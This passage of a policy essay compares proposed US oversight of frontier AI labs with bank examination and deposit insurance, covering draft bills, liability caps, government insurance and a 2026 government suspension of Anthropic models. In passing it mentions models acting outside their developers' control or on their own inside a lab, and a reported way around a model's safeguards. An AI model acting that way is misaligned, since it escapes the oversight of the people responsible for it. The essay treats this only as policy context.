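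| Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | Evaluators who certify themselves | Persuade a court that the model is dangerous | Overridden |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Independent private bodies | Block the model | Stronger ones survive |
| MONITOR Act | Independent private bodies | Refuse to approve its release | Stronger ones survive |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government staff inside the labs | Block its release or issue an emergency order | Stronger ones survive |

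The Great American AI Act comes closest to an exchange. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published it as a discussion draft on June 4. Obernolte had long wanted to override state AI laws and Trahan wanted more oversight, so each gave the other something.

Labs with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish a safety framework and hire a CAISI-licensed auditor. Twice a year, the auditor would check whether the lab was following its framework and whether the framework was good enough. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office says auditors must get "sufficient access to company materials" and send their reports to CAISI. CAISI could revoke the license of an auditor who lacked independence or used obsolete methods. It could also pay technical experts more than the normal civil service scale allows, and its budget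 would rise to $100 million a year.

The framework would have to cover internal use and state whether a model posed a catastrophic risk, which the draft defines as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in property damage. Penalties would run up to $1 million a day, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*. A full year of maximum penalties would total $365 million, which would ruin the smallest company covered but would be less than 1% of revenue for a company earning $50 billion.

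In return, states could not enforce any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model for three years. CAISI's own powers would also expire three years after the law passed, so Congress would have to renegotiate those powers and the limit on state laws at about the same time. In banking, by contrast, deposit insurance has proved much more durable than bank examinations.

Preemption would also benefit every developer, including those too small to need an auditor. A lab that obstructed its auditor would be fined but would keep the preemption, whereas the FDIC can threaten to end an individual bank's insurance.

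Bullock considers the draft the best federal plan for AI safety proposed by July, but would not pass it as written, partly because it is unclear what happens if an auditor finds a lab's precautions inadequate. CAISI could fine a lab for failing to hire an auditor or for withholding records, but a lab that hired an auditor and provided its records could perhaps ignore the auditor's advice. The auditor would also be immune from lawsuits over losses caused by the models it had audited. Bullock worries that in Illinois the fear of lawsuits will be the only thing keeping auditors honest. With the federal draft's immunity, their honesty would depend almost entirely on CAISI's willingness to revoke licenses.

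Bullock also objects to the breadth of the preemption. The draft defines "development" to include deciding, before deployment, whether a model meets safety thresholds. It would override the California, New York and Illinois safety laws. According to Trahan's office, it would also override a California law that makes developers summarize their training data. Bullock would accept federal rules on audits, transparency and incident reports that replaced only state rules on the same subjects. He also thinks a weak federal program would be worth having, because it takes years to build an agency that can regulate something this complicated.

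The industry worried more about the auditors than about the preemption. Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, which represents technology companies, told Roll Call that the "aggressive auditing regime" could put trade secrets at risk. Safety groups objected to the preemption instead. Brad Carson, a former congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called it a "generational mistake" that would turn the current floor on state laws into a federal ceiling. In September, ARI and dozens of other organizations sent a letter asking the Senate not to give up strong state laws "in exchange for weaker federal standards" (ARI, 2026). The letter also asked for mandatory audits and more examination of models before labs use them internally.

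Preemption has been unpopular in Congress for some time. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium on state AI laws, according to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). The moratorium offered almost nothing in place of the state laws, so the vote doesn't show that Congress would reject preemption if it got something substantial in return.

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the AI safety part of their draft as the FRONTIER Act on July 23. It covered developers that had trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that the bill would have let the commerce secretary order a developer to suspend or restrict a model, even one used only internally. Its preemption was narrower, covering new state laws on transparency, outside audits and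 incident reporting. *Congress moves at tech pace* adds that developers would have had to report incidents within 72 hours and the GAO would have checked the auditors' independence every year.

Within seven weeks, the sponsors had asked labs for more and offered them less, but they still presented uniform rules as an advantage for everyone. In a release from Rep. Obernolte's office, cosponsor Scott Peters contrasted the bill with a "fifty-state patchwork".

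### Anthropic's draft

In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. The bill also paired outside evaluation with preemption, on terms much better for the labs. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, explains that evaluators would assess each lab for catastrophic risk but could certify themselves. The Commerce Department could never set standards for the evaluators or for what counts as a safe model.

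To stop a dangerous model, the department would have to make its own detailed case in federal court, separate from the evaluators' findings. The judge would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to weigh the harm the order could do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety group, objected that the draft didn't tell the judge to weigh the harm of not stopping the model. State legislatures and courts could not suspend a model over catastrophic risks. Calvin thought this would probably make it harder to block a model than under existing law.

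Even if an evaluator found that a model was dangerous, the government would still have to make its case from the beginning before a judge. Nineteenth-century comptrollers were similarly limited because they had to sue to revoke a bank's charter.

The company had a reasonable motive to want a judge involved, because in June the government had forced it to withdraw a model without a hearing. Even the FDIC has to offer a hearing before it ends a bank's insurance. But a bill could let the government stop a model at once and give the lab a quick appeal, which would protect the lab from arbitrary orders without leaving a dangerous model running during the appeal.

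Hashim says the draft has good provisions on security and on the risks of automated AI research. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the preemption language was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

### The bills now before Congress

By early December, preemption was largely no longer on offer. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills, none of which would override stronger state laws. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated, and let the government block dangerous ones.

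Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the lightest of the bills and sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte, who led the original bill with Trahan, has not signed on to the new one, though the two are still talking. Republican support does not always require preemption, since the SAFE AI Act omits it and has a Republican backer, Celeste Maloy of Utah.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require labs to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. A formal license might be better for a lab than June's export controls, because the lab would know in advance whom to ask and what to show them.

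The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Maloy and the Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, comes closest to bank examination. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before both internal and external deployment. The models would have to meet government standards. CAISI could also require a company to stay within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and maintain a certain level of human oversight, which would let CAISI forbid fully automated AI research. Bank supervisors use nearly the same power when they stop a poorly rated bank from expanding.

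Labs would get no relief from lawsuits in return. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, so a lab would face both examiners and more legal risk. Combining the two makes some sense because examiners miss things, and a lab that expects to pay for the damage has a reason to look for whatever they missed. But the sponsors are relying on compulsion, and offer labs no benefit like the deposit insurance that led state banks to accept federal examiners in 1933.

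The draft's main weakness is timing. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed the draft in January 2027, government evaluators might not arrive until the middle of 2028. The FDIC got ready in a few months in 1933, but it could draw on experienced bank examiners.

None of the three bills is close to passing. Democrats take control of Congress in January, according to Hashim and colleagues, but they would still need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto. Until one becomes law, any federal examiner or outside auditor at an AI lab, apart from those the states require, will be there because the lab agreed to it.

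## What could take the place of deposit insurance for AI labs

Deposit insurance stops runs, but it also means the government can lose money when any insured bank fails, and banks can hardly do business without it. Congress could offer AI labs benefits such as protection from lawsuits or help with borrowing in exchange for examination. None of these would do everything that deposit insurance does, and some could make AI more dangerous.

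| | Banks | AI labs |
|---|---|---|
| Danger that the benefit itself reduces | Runs | None, for most of the benefits proposed |
| Who pays when things go wrong | The insurance fund, then other banks | Mostly the victims |
| What the firm can't do without | Depositors' confidence | Computing power, money and freedom to release its models |
| Measure of safety | Capital | None that experts agree on |
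| What the government can do in an emergency | Take over the whole bank | Order a model off the market |
| Number of firms | More than 4,000 | About five |

### Runs and races

Deposit insurance makes a bank safer in one way, because depositors who know they will get their money back have no reason to join a bank run, though it also tempts the owners to take more risk. The main dangers from AI are that someone will use a model to build a weapon or attack a computer network, or that a model will act outside its developer's control. A tax credit or protection from lawsuits would not make either of these less likely.

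The closest equivalent to a bank run among AI labs is a race to release models. A lab that expects its rivals to release new models soon has a reason to cut its own testing short, much as a depositor who expects others to withdraw has a reason to withdraw first. Reassurance ends a run because a depositor who trusts the others to stay gains nothing by leaving. It probably wouldn't end a race, because a lab that trusts its rivals to wait may gain even more by going ahead and having the market to itself. Labs would therefore need enforced limits. Thomas's proposal to let labs cooperate on safety without breaking antitrust law would help a little, but only with labs that already want to slow down.

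### Who would lose money

The FDIC pays when an insured bank fails, which gives it a reason to find out early whether a bank is in trouble. No agency would face a similar bill after an AI disaster. The victims would bear most of the loss, and the lab would pay whatever a court could make it pay.

The government might still end up paying. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), Cristian Trout, an independent researcher, argues that governments can't credibly promise to let a critical industry collapse or to leave disaster victims without help. In Trout's view, the government is therefore already an informal insurer that collects no premiums. This is a good argument that the public has money at stake in AI labs. However, the cost would be spread across disaster relief, hospitals and lost taxes, so no official would have to explain a loss in an agency's accounts. The prospect of such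 a loss doesn't guarantee vigilance either, since the FDIC stood to lose billions at Signature Bank and still acted too late.

The government could also put money at risk by owning shares in the labs. President Trump said in June 2026 that it might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI has reportedly offered the government a stake, while PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) found no sign that Anthropic had done so.

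Owning shares in AI labs would give the government the wrong incentive. An insurer loses money if a gamble fails and gains nothing if it succeeds, but a shareholder profits from the success. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, so a 5% stake at that valuation would be worth about $48 billion. If ordering the company to withhold a dangerous model cut its value by a tenth, the government would lose nearly $5 billion.

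### What a lab cannot do without

A bank that lost its insurance would probably lose its depositors within days. AI labs have raised large sums and attracted customers without anything like deposit insurance. They depend on computing power, investment and skilled staff, which they get mostly from private sources.

AI labs also need the government not to stop them. On June 12, 2026, the government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled both for every customer to be sure of complying. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), developers' automated work stopped halfway through, and companies rushed to switch to rival models, including cheaper Chinese ones. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, pointed out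 that investors would have to worry that the government could turn off the company's models whenever it liked.

Freedom to release models is thus the closest thing a lab has to a bank's deposit insurance. But labs already had this freedom, whereas banks get their guarantee from the FDIC. It became something to bargain over only when the government showed that it could take it away.

### Measuring the danger and stopping it

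A bank's capital can be compared with a legal minimum, although examiners can get the figure wrong, and at Silicon Valley Bank the official figure was badly misleading. If a bank has too little capital, the agencies can put it into receivership, meaning a government-appointed manager takes it over. They can do this without notice or a hearing, as Menand explains. The FDIC then usually finds a buyer, often over a weekend, and customers can use their money on Monday.

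The June order to suspend access to Fable 5 was the nearest AI equivalent. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, three days after the models' release, and gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic believed the government had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. After reviewing a demonstration, it said the technique had found only a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted that the government had not published the order, so outsiders could not easily judge who was right. The government and Anthropic also had no measure like a bank's capital ratio to argue about.

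The government can evidently take a model off the market as fast as it can close a bank. But nobody arranged for another lab to take over Fable's customers, so their service was interrupted. The lab also still has the model after sales end. As Anthropic described the order, it did not stop the company's American employees from using the models. If the danger came from a model acting on its own inside the lab, or from a thief who had copied its weights, blocking customers would not reduce it. A proper equivalent of receivership would let officials secure the weights and halt internal use, and would need staff who had rehearsed doing so.

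### Learning from a handful of labs

Much of the evidence that bank examinations work comes from comparing similar banks, such as those just above and just below a size limit, which nobody can do with AI labs. If each of five labs had a 1% chance of causing a disaster in any year, the country could expect one disaster about every 20 years. If examiners halved the risk, that would become one every 40 years, and it would take many decades to tell whether they had made a difference. Researchers could count smaller incidents instead, but the count will also rise when a lab looks harder for them.

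AI labs would also be harder to insure than banks because there are so few of them. The FDIC can set premiums using a long record of bank failures and spread its losses over thousands of banks. An insurer of AI labs would have almost no record to work from, and one disaster could cost more than all the labs it insured would pay in premiums in a century.

A small industry is easier to inspect. With roughly five leading labs, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new market in private assessors, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). That seems right, and government assessment would also avoid relying on auditors who have only two or three clients and can't afford to lose any.

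### Five benefits compared

| Benefit | Does it make AI safer in itself? | Does it give the government money to lose? | How badly do labs need it? | Could the government take it from one lab? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | No, and it may remove protections | No | It saves them trouble | Only if the law says so |
| A cap on liability | No, it weakens the reason to be careful | Only if the government pays victims the rest | More as the risks grow | Yes |
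| Government cover for extreme losses | Only if the price reflects the risk | Yes | Not much yet | Yes |
| Help with financing | No, and it may speed up development | Yes | Some do, at times | Mostly before the money is lent |
| Permission to operate | Yes, if the government refuses dangerous models | No | Very badly | Yes |

Preemption, a federal override of state AI laws, is the benefit members of Congress have most often proposed. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), Senate negotiators were working in September 2026 on a draft that combined preemption with a legal duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models. A single set of rules would be more convenient for labs, but that convenience doesn't make any model safer, and preemption can also stop states from responding to dangers nobody has noticed yet. Bullock was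 more worried about losing the stronger laws that states might pass between 2027 and 2029 than about losing the existing ones.

A law could make preemption more like insurance by granting it to each lab separately. A lab that obstructed its examiners would lose preemption and be subject to state safety laws again. This would be messy, but it would give examiners a threat they could use.

### A cap on what labs have to pay

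If an AI model has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion in harm, the expected harm is $1 billion. If a $200 million safeguard would halve that chance, it would reduce the expected harm by $500 million, so the lab ought to buy it.

If the lab would have to pay for all the harm, it also saves $500 million and has good reason to spend $200 million on the safeguard. Now suppose Congress caps its liability at $5 billion. The safeguard then lowers the lab's expected bill only from $50 million to $25 million, so the lab would be spending $200 million to save $25 million.

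| The most the lab could have to pay | What the safeguard saves the lab | Is it worth $200 million to the lab? |
|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | $25 million | No |
| $20 billion | $100 million | No |
| $40 billion | $200 million | Break-even |
| $100 billion | $500 million | Yes |

With any cap below $40 billion, the lab would lose money by choosing the safeguard, so examiners would have to require it. They would first have to know that the safeguard existed and roughly how well it worked. A liability cap therefore makes examination both more necessary and harder, as deposit insurance does at a bank.

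A lab's limited assets already work like a cap on liability. If a lab could raise only $20 billion before going bankrupt, the safeguard would save it just $100 million, even with no cap in the law. Congress can't fix this by making the lab fully liable, because a court can't collect more than the lab can pay.

The example leaves out the damage a disaster would probably do to the lab's own business. If a disaster cut the value of a $965 billion company by 10%, halving its likelihood would save the owners about $480 million, which more than pays for the safeguard. So owners of a very valuable lab may buy some safeguards that the law gives them no reason to buy. They have less reason to do so if nobody could trace the harm to their model, or if the lab is close to failing anyway. For the largest disasters, even the prospect of losing the whole company is too weak an incentive. With a 1% chance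 of $10 trillion in harm, a safeguard that halved the chance would be worth $50 billion to society, but at most about $5 billion to the owners.

In Illinois, OpenAI backed a bill more generous to developers than a cap. State Senator Bill Cunningham introduced the bill, SB 3444, in February 2026, according to PPC Land. It would have protected developers from liability for harm that exceeded a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage, unless they caused it intentionally or recklessly. A careless developer might therefore have to pay for $900 million of property damage but pay nothing for $2 billion. In the example above, a lab with this protection would save nothing in legal costs by buying the safeguard.

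In return, a developer had to publish a safety plan. Munis (2026) reports in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* that the bill had no way to enforce this. The law professor Gabriel Weil called the requirement very weak in exchange for "near total protection from liability", and Anthropic opposed the bill as a "get-out-of-jail-free card". OpenAI said the approach reduced the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. Illinois later enacted SB 315, its audit law.

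SB 3444 came closer to the banking exchange in one provision, under which a developer could also comply by signing a qualifying agreement with a federal agency, according to BillTrack50. A stricter version could limit the protection to periods when federal examiners had full access to the lab. The examiners would still have to make up for all the caution that the protection removed, and the record of bank examination gives little reason to expect that they could.

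Some members of Congress want to increase developers' liability instead. A House Democrat's draft of October 2026 would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that liability for severe harms, with no blanket exemption, would create consequences for a lab that fails in its other duties.

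### Government cover for extreme losses

The government already shares the cost of nuclear accidents with the industry under the Price-Anderson Act. Private insurers cover roughly the first $500 million, the nuclear companies together cover about the next $13 billion, and the government is responsible for the rest. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) proposes a similar arrangement for AI. If the government commits to sharing the cost before a disaster happens, it can ask for something in return, such as better security, more openness or premiums. Officials had no time to negotiate such terms during the bank rescue of March 2023.

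Each layer would give someone a financial reason to reduce the risk, though not always a strong one. In the $100 billion example, insurers covering the first $500 million would expect to lose $5 million. Halving the risk would save them $2.5 million, which doesn't pay for much inspection. The middle layer is more promising. If five labs had to share $13 billion after a disaster at any one of them, each could owe $2.6 billion for a rival's mistake, so they would have a reason to watch one another, as Indiana's banks did. The government would pay the remaining $86.5 billion, so it would have by far the most to gain from sending in examiners.

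Trout would require developers that use more than a set amount of computing power to buy government insurance, with a fee for each training run based on its risk. Nuclear operators paid fees based on their plants' maximum power output, so being careful didn't lower their fees. A fee based on risk would fix the problem with the liability cap. If the lab paid for the first $5 billion of harm and the government for the other $95 billion, a fair fee would be $950 million. The safeguard would cut the fee to $475 million and save the lab another $25 million on its own share of the harm. The lab would save $500 million in total, the same amount the safeguard saves society.

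Trout proposes estimating the risk mainly by surveying experts, including the labs' own. The survey would pay a bonus for answers that turn out to be more common than the experts predicted. If 30% of them put the chance of a disaster above 1%, but on average they had predicted that 15% would, everyone who gave that answer would earn a bonus. People tend to think that others share their views, so each expert can expect her honest opinion to be more common than the rest predict. Honest answers should therefore earn bonuses if most of the other experts are honest too. Trout argues that this would be cheaper than relying heavily on inspections, and that labs could show how risky their models are without handing over their secrets.

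The survey might give a reasonable estimate for the whole industry, but it is less convincing as a way to price one lab's risk. Because a lab wants a low fee, Trout suggests possibly ignoring its answers when setting that fee. But that leaves the decision to people who, unlike examiners, can't check whether the lab has installed the safeguard. Some of them also work for its competitors. The FDIC's experience at Washington Mutual suggests that an insured firm learns very little from its premiums unless somebody with access has judged the risk correctly.

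Trout would use some of the fees to match the labs' contributions to safety research, under a formula that favors projects with several backers. The formula adds up the square roots of the contributions and squares the total. A project that received $1 million from each of four labs would end up with $16 million, $12 million of it from the government, while a project that received $4 million from a single lab would get nothing from the government. This is the only financial benefit on offer that would directly pay for making AI safer.

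The usual objection to state-backed compensation is that the public takes the losses while companies keep the profits, as *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) explains. It notes that few scholars support full state coverage, except where the government takes part in the risky activity or benefits from it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) warns that a badly designed program would create severe moral hazard. It recommends requiring developers to buy substantial cover for specific catastrophes from insurers they don't own. Private insurers would then have a reason to scrutinize developers' risks. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, is hopeful about insurers acting as partial regulators but doesn't claim that they could fully replace government regulation.

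Insurance also stops making sense for the worst outcomes. Trout concedes in a footnote that governments couldn't pay for a catastrophe that threatened humanity's existence. The government would already have every reason to prevent one, and a premium wouldn't strengthen that incentive.

### Help with financing

*OpenAI Floats Federal Support for AI Infrastructure* (Wheeler, 2025) quotes OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, who in November 2025 suggested a federal guarantee "that allows the financing to happen" for AI computing infrastructure. Lenders charge less interest when the government guarantees to repay them if the borrower can't. On $50 billion of debt, paying 5% instead of 8% would save a lab $1.5 billion a year. That benefit is large and much easier to value than preemption.

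The idea lasted about two days. Friar withdrew the word "backstop", and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company didn't have or want guarantees for its data centers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn’t Want a Government Bailout for AI* (2025). Officials then ruled out a backstop, Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025) reported. Senator Warren wasn't reassured, noting in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025) that OpenAI had asked the White House in October for loan guarantees or grants, and wanted a tax credit for chip factories extended to data centers. She suspected that the company was tying itself so closely to the economy that the government would have to rescue it.

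Albergotti (2025) argues in *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout* that no technology company is too big to fail and that banks are a poor comparison. Events in June 2026 give this view some support, because Fable's customers started moving to other models almost at once. A lab's bankruptcy could hurt its lenders badly without leaving the public unable to use AI.

A government that guaranteed a lab's debts would want to inspect the lab, as any large creditor would, but mainly to find out whether it could repay. Its examiners would therefore study the lab's sales forecasts long before its safety tests. Worse, the government would lose money if the lab had to withdraw a popular model. The guarantee would also make loans cheaper, which would pay for more data centers and speed up the technology that the examiners were supposed to keep up with.

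### Permission to operate

Anthropic got its models back at the end of June and, according to Bove, promised in return to give the government future models for testing before release and to set up dedicated research teams to work on its concerns. Anthropic also described closer cooperation on research and information sharing. No law required any of this, but the company had just learned what the government could do to it. Permission to operate led to more cooperation in a few weeks than any financial benefit has so far.

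Nobody had written down the terms. Fortune (2026) noted that officials denied licensing models, but relayed a report that the government and the labs were working on voluntary standards, at least for cybersecurity. A lab that met the standards could reasonably expect the government not to object to a release. According to Axios, both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted the administration to make the review process official.

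Permission does better than the other benefits on most of the tests in the table above. Labs need it, the government can withhold it from one lab without affecting the others, and withholding it can keep a dangerous model away from the public. Its main weakness is that the government loses no money when it decides badly. An official risks blame both for approving a harmful model and for delaying a harmless one while a Chinese competitor catches up, so the decision may depend largely on which kind of blame seems more likely at the time. A permission system also doesn't protect anyone from models deployed internally unless labs need permission for that too.

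### Requiring examination or paying for it

Congress doesn't have to give labs anything in return for examining them. The federal government examined national banks for seventy years before it insured their deposits, and Wills points out that supervision is well established in aviation, medicine and environmental protection, where companies get no such guarantee. If a lab can cause harm far beyond what it could pay for, that is a good enough reason for the government to examine it.

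Deposit insurance has proved more durable than bank examination, which is also a practical argument for simply mandating examination of labs. If labs received a liability cap in exchange for examination, they might keep the cap long after the examiners had lost their budget, leaving the public worse off than if Congress had done nothing. A plain mandate could also weaken over time, but labs would not be left with a liability cap.

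Supporters of an exchange can reply that examiners need cooperation as well as legal powers, because they would depend on a lab's staff to explain its systems and point them to the right records. Banks with a merger pending fix problems faster because they want something from their regulators, and a lab that wanted to keep a benefit might do the same. But the benefit needn't be money or legal protection. Wills expects labs to cooperate partly because supervisors can go easier on those that are open with them, and a quick decision on a new model would probably be worth more to a lab than most subsidies.

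The other argument for an exchange is that it wins votes, but a large benefit can lose as many supporters as it gains. Preemption brought Obernolte and Trahan together on the Great American AI Act, but groups representing industry, civil society and labor all opposed the bill, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the Alliance for Secure AI, liked the bill's attention to catastrophic risk but opposed it over preemption. ArcaMax quotes Steinhauser as saying that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". Bullock thought that most safety groups would support the bill or stay neutral if it clearly replaced only the state laws on the same subjects, so a smaller benefit may be enough.

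A mandate therefore looks better than an exchange, if Congress can pass one. The most useful thing to offer labs with it is a fair procedure, with a deadline for each decision, written reasons and a quick appeal. This would cost the public little and not make labs less careful. Anthropic asked for much the same thing while its models were switched off, saying the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

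If Congress can't pass an examination requirement without offering labs a larger benefit, it could at least make the benefit expire. Trout recommends an end date for government cover so that it doesn't outlast its usefulness. Congress could go further and end a lab's benefit automatically if a year passes without a full examination, even if the government caused the delay. Labs would then have a reason to lobby for a well-staffed examiner. A lab that lost its liability cap would only have to pay for more of the harm it caused. Deposit insurance couldn't work this way, because ending it would punish depositors and might start a run.
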